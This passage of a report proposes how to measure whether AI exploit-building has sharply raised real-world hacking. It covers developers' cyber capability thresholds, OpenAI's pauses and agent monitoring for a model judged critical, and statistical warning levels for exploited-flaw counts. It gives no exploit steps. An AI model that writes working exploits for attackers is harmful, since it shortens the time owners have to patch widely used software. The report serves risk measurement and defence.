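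CISA added the flaws to its catalog on Monday 26 October and gave agencies until Thursday to patch them. Greig (2026) wrote in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that experts had by then played down the threat of mass exploitation because nobody had published a working exploit, although several researchers had built one by Sunday. Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*, found no sign of mass exploitation as of 27 October.

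This case involved both shared software and late patching, yet the damage seems to have been limited. One week is too short to be sure, since attackers may have broken in unnoticed or may return to unpatched servers. Website owners also had several days to install the fix because reliable exploits were hard to write. AI models are getting better at writing them, so owners may have less time to patch the next flaw in such widely used software.

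## Which measurements would signal a step change

A capability threshold is a level of ability that an AI developer decides in advance will call for extra safeguards. The developer can test a model against it before release, so it gives an early warning, but a model can reach it without anyone having suffered an attack. An outcome threshold is a level of actual harm, such as a number of exploited flaws or an amount of lost money. It measures what matters, but a crossing is detected late because investigators often need months to find and count attacks.

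### The thresholds that developers have set

Most large AI developers use capability thresholds for hacking, according to *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a comparison of policies by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which they belong. Most of the policies cover a model's ability to help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and its ability to carry out a whole attack without a person. The amount of computing power used in training is easier to measure but is a poorer guide to danger.

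| Developer | Threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, tier 2 (roughly its "High" level) | The model removes obstacles to scaling up attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets |
| OpenAI, tier 3 (its "Critical" level) | Without human help, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or it plans and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal |
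| Google DeepMind, cyber uplift level 1 | The model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Amazon | The model helps a moderately skilled person discover valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation |
| Meta, second of three | The model finds critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software and reliably exploits them before defenders can patch |
| Anthropic | None for hacking in its July 2026 policy |

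OpenAI's tiers come from its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The others, except Anthropic's, come from the Forum's comparison. The Forum classes Meta's threshold as an outcome threshold because it names a harmful result. But Meta's threshold describes what a model could do, so reaching it would also give a warning before the harm.

Many of the definitions use vague words. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers have not agreed on how much help is "significant" or which targets count as well protected. Most thresholds also concern unskilled attackers and leave out the highly skilled groups that might do the most harm.

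OpenAI wrote its governance framework partly to comply with a Californian law and with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which developers explain how they assess and reduce systemic risks, including cyber offence. OpenAI chose its own tiers, so a company can follow the code and still decide what level counts as dangerous.

The same framework also sets an outcome threshold, under which OpenAI counts a harm as severe if a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. By the usual estimates, WannaCry and NotPetya both exceeded the financial threshold. However, 20,000 break-ins that cost $100,000 each would add up to $2 billion, and none of them would come close to the threshold. The Forum likewise leaves open how to treat help that makes many novices slightly more dangerous.

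### What happened when models reached them

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in hacking capability for the first time. Six months later, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, which it was still developing. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

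On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported further delays. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. Monitoring used about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI took these measures in response to the Hugging Face break-in as well as the threshold.

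On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model two days later, 27 days after the first warning.

The decision required judgment because the threshold calls for exploits in "many" critical systems, while OpenAI's published examples come mainly from browsers and one operating system. Irregular, which also tested Astra, did not think the model could break into fully hardened targets. A company that waits for certainty may release a dangerous model in the meantime, and OpenAI began to act when it could no longer rule out the danger.

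Anthropic, by contrast, has dropped hacking from its written thresholds. In February 2026 the Forum still listed an Anthropic threshold for the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated and destructive attacks. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI and automated research, but none for hacking. This may be because the policy covers only the most extreme harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

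Anthropic still blocks most security work on its public models and lets vetted professionals apply for one of three levels of access, according to its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reported that in November the company postponed its latest model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory. Without a published threshold for hacking, outsiders have less to check such decisions against.

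Researchers can also use a capability threshold to estimate when models that nobody controls will pose a risk. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind the best closed ones, some of them should match Astra between January and April 2027, though a jump as large as Astra's could take longer to match. Researchers need a reliable baseline for outcome measures before then.

### Counting the flaws that attackers use

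One way to detect an increase in exploitation is to count the flaws that attackers exploit within 30 or 90 days of disclosure, so that every flaw has the same amount of time to come under attack. A lasting rise would suggest that attackers were exploiting more new flaws, as we would expect if AI builds exploits from patches.

For flaws disclosed in the second half of 2026, a 30-day count is complete on 30 January 2027 and a 90-day count on 31 March. But the 30-day count is more sensitive to slow record-keeping. If attackers use a flaw on day 20 and a catalog dates the exploitation to day 40, only the 90-day count includes it. The 30-day count would therefore rise if catalogs became faster, even if attackers did nothing new. Both counts miss old flaws that AI has made worth exploiting, so those need a separate count.

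The yearly count of exploited zero-days would show whether attackers are using more flaws that have no fix. Google's totals ranged from 60 to 100 between 2021 and 2025. A total above 100 would be a record, but that could happen by chance. If nothing has changed and the years are independent, the sixth year has a 1 in 6 chance of being the highest so far. The chance that the sixth and seventh years both exceed all of the first five is 1 in 21. One year above 100 is therefore weak evidence of a step change, and two in a row would be much stronger. Better detection could still explain either result.

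The share of disclosed flaws that attackers exploit is a poor sign of a step change because it can fall while attacks increase, as it did in VulnCheck's data for early 2026. It does help administrators decide which patches can wait.

### How large a rise has to be

Counts vary by chance even when attackers behave in the same way. If exploited flaws turn up independently at a steady rate, a count that averages n has a standard deviation of √n. The difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of

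√(n + n) = √(2n)

VulnCheck has recorded about 200 flaws per half-year that came under attack within 31 days. The difference between two half-years therefore has a standard deviation of √400, or 20 flaws. Chance alone would produce a rise of more than two standard deviations, or 40 flaws, only about once in 40 comparisons, so a 20 percent rise is a reasonable minimum for signalling a step change.

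| Average count per period | Smallest rise that stands out | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 14 | 57% |
| 90 (about a year of Google's zero-days) | 27 | 30% |
| 200 (VulnCheck's early exploitation) | 40 | 20% |
| 495 (VulnCheck's newly exploited flaws, any age) | 63 | 13% |

By this standard, the 10 percent rise in VulnCheck's total in early 2026 could easily be chance.

Using a longer baseline, by comparing the new half-year with the average of four earlier ones, lowers the standard deviation of the difference to √(200 + 200/4), or about 16, so a rise of 32 flaws (two standard deviations) stands out.

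Exploited flaws are not always independent, however. One criminal group may start attacking several plugins at once, or one company may report a batch of attacks together. If the 200 flaws came in 50 groups of four, the number of groups would have a standard deviation of about 7, equivalent to 28 flaws. The difference between two half-years would have a standard deviation of about 40 flaws, so a rise would have to reach about 80 flaws, or 40 percent, to stand out from chance variation. VulnCheck's counts of 196, 194 and about 200 show no sign of clustering, since they vary less than counts of even independent flaws usually would, but three counts are too few to rule it out.

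Changes in detection are harder to allow for. If catalogs record half of the flaws attackers use and later record 60 percent, the count rises by 20 percent with no change in the attacks. The records also depend on a few organisations. Garrity lists 79 sources that were first to report exploitation of a flaw in early 2026, but the top three were first to report 191 of the 495 flaws.

Imported records can have an even larger effect. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found 19 days on which a single catalog listed 25 or more flaws. A researcher can reduce these problems by leaving out such batches and counting only reports from sources that operated throughout the period. The count would be smaller and more affected by chance, but a rise would be easier to interpret.

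### Signs that exploits have become cheap

Attacks on software with only a few hundred users would be the most specific evidence that AI had reduced the up-front work of developing an exploit, because such programs are worth attacking only when that work is small.

Researchers could record how many exposed machines ran each program when attackers first exploited it, and track the median over time. VulnCheck already looks for machines on the public internet that still have newly exploited flaws. A falling median would be a warning, but spies have always attacked rare programs used by important targets, so it would be better to count only cases in which attackers targeted unrelated victims. WordPress plugins would need separate treatment because small companies write them, but criminals can attack thousands of sites in the same way. Researchers could also miss the change altogether, because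 honeypots mostly imitate popular products.

Another sign would be unskilled groups using advanced exploits. This would suggest attackers no longer needed rare expertise, a change many developers try to anticipate with their thresholds. But criminals can also buy or copy an exploit that experts wrote, as they did with Coruna. Stronger evidence would be a group with no known supplier using a reliable, previously unseen exploit for a difficult flaw. Investigators would also have to judge the group's skill from its mistakes elsewhere, because if they treated an advanced exploit as proof of skill, they could never identify an unskilled group using one.

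### What rediscovery would show

Rediscovery indicates whether searchers are running out of flaws. Suppose one team finds 200 flaws in a program and another finds 150, with 30 in common. If every flaw is equally easy to find and the teams work independently, the program has about

200 × 150 / 30 = 1,000 flaws

Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. A larger overlap implies that fewer flaws remain.

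The method fails if both teams use the same AI model. They may then both find the same 60 flaws because the model detects the same kinds of mistake each time. The estimate would fall to 500 flaws even though the program still had 1,000. To get a useful rate, researchers would have to compare searches by different models and by people. They would also have to set the amount of searching in advance, because anyone who searches longer finds more of the flaws that others have found.

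The older estimates of rediscovery within a year, from 6 to about 13 percent, are a rough baseline. If the rate were several times higher, a secret flaw would be much less likely to stay secret. That could help or harm the public, depending on whether the second finder reported the flaw or exploited it.

### Losses that arrive together

Only losses can show directly that exploitation has become systemic. If insured companies suffer break-ins independently and each faces a small risk, the variance of the yearly number of claims about equals its average. In the earlier example of 10,000 insured companies, a correlation of 0.01 between any two companies' break-ins raises the ratio of variance to average from about 1 to about 100.

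Insurers could calculate this ratio from their claims each month, but outsiders rarely see those records. Insurers would have to adjust for growth in the number of policies and exclude accidents such as the CrowdStrike outage. More importantly, the largest losses are too rare for the ratio to stabilize quickly, so neither a quiet period nor a single disaster would show whether the risk had changed. If AI doubled the yearly chance of a systemic attack from 10 to 20 percent, there would still be a one-in-three chance of no such attack in five years. At the old rate, there would be a 41 percent chance of at least one.

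Smaller events can provide an earlier measure. Response firms could count how many of their clients were attacked through the same flaw in the same week, even if every client recovered. They could also track the size of patch backlogs. A rise in these numbers would show that a large event was becoming more likely, but not inevitable.

### How large the earlier steps were

Earlier forms of automation show which measurements changed when part of an attack became easy. The table compares these earlier forms with two changes that AI has brought.

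| Change | Quantity | Before | After | Approximate factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZMap (2013) | Time for one machine to scan the IPv4 internet | 62 to 116 days | 44 minutes | 2,000 to 3,800 |
| Worms, from Morris's to Code Red | Machines infected by one release | Several thousand (1988) | 359,000 (2001) | 100 |
| Exploit kits | Lowest price for using Blackhole's exploits | $1,500 for a licence | $50 for the shortest rental | 30 |
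| AI exploit-building, from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | Working exploits built from the same 898 flaws | 15 | 157 | 10 |
| AI searching by firms with Mythos Preview | Flaws disclosed, relative to Chinese firms | 1 | 2.2 | 2 |

The factors measure different things, so a larger factor does not necessarily mean a greater danger. The growth of the internet between 1988 and 2001 partly explains the factor for worms.

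None of the three earlier changes would have stood out in a count of exploited flaws. Code Red and Slammer each infected tens or hundreds of thousands of machines through a single flaw, so each would have added only one entry to a modern catalog. Blackhole relied on a few flaws, mostly old ones. In 2001, a count of infected machines would have shown within hours what was then the worst increase in attacks.

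Using AI to build exploits should affect the counts differently, because it mainly reduces the work done once per flaw. The number of exploited flaws should rise, and the typical program under attack should be less widely used. If AI also automated the work on each victim, the number of victims per flaw could rise too. Both counts need to be measured, because victims per flaw could grow while the number of exploited flaws stayed flat.

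The rise in worm attacks after 2001 lasted only a few years. Six months of data would have shown the increase but not whether it was permanent.

### Choosing the test before seeing the results

For early 2026, VulnCheck's count of flaws exploited within 31 days suggests no change, while Google's monthly count suggests a large increase. Both counts may be correct, so a writer who chooses a measure after seeing the data can support either conclusion by citing only one.

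Watching many measures also produces false alarms. If chance pushes one measure past the two-standard-deviation limit in 2.5 percent of periods, the probability that at least one of seven independent measures passes it is

1 − 0.975⁷ ≈ 16 percent

Seven measures, each with two windows and three comparison groups, give 42 combinations. If these were independent, the probability of at least one false positive would be about 65 percent. Real measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but still far above the 2.5 percent for a single test. Researchers can avoid this problem by publishing one main measure, its window and its comparison group before the period begins, and treating the others as supporting evidence.

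The comparison group should consist of attacks that AI is unlikely to affect. These could be attacks on flaws that already had a reliable public exploit on the day of disclosure, since attackers did not need AI to build one. If attacks on these flaws and on harder ones rise by the same proportion, better detection is a likely explanation. AI becomes more plausible if only attacks on the harder flaws rise. Flaws in both groups also have to be recorded consistently. Mosk checked this for the Chinese firms by looking at who published their flaws. If China had tightened its disclosure rules, issuers other than the vendors should have published a larger share, but that share did not change.

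The warning levels below are illustrations, not standards that a regulator or company has adopted. The past levels come from the sources discussed earlier.

| Measure | Past level | Illustrative warning level |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws exploited within 31 days (VulnCheck) | About 200 per half-year | More than 280 in two half-years in a row |
| Zero-days (Google) | 60 to 100 a year | More than 100 in two years in a row |
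| Exploited share of disclosed flaws | About 1 to 3 percent | None, because defenders' discoveries change it |
| Exposed machines running a newly exploited program | No published baseline | Median falls by half and stays there for a year |
| New advanced exploits used by unskilled groups | Isolated cases | Five unconnected groups in one year |
| Rediscovery within a year | 6 to 13 percent | More than 25 percent between different models |
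| Organisations attacked through one flaw in one week | No published baseline | Twice the highest yearly average on record, for two years |

The first of these could be the main measure, with the four half-years of 2024 and 2025 as its baseline, because they came before Mythos Preview and so do not include its effects. The limit of 280 flaws is 40 percent above the past level. Even if exploited flaws came in groups of four, a single half-year would exceed 280 by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

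Because the test is this cautious, it would usually miss a real and permanent 20 percent rise in early exploitation, though it would easily detect a doubling. A test that began in January 2027 would also need data on all of that year's flaws, plus a month for the last of them to come under attack, so the earliest possible result would come at the end of January 2028.
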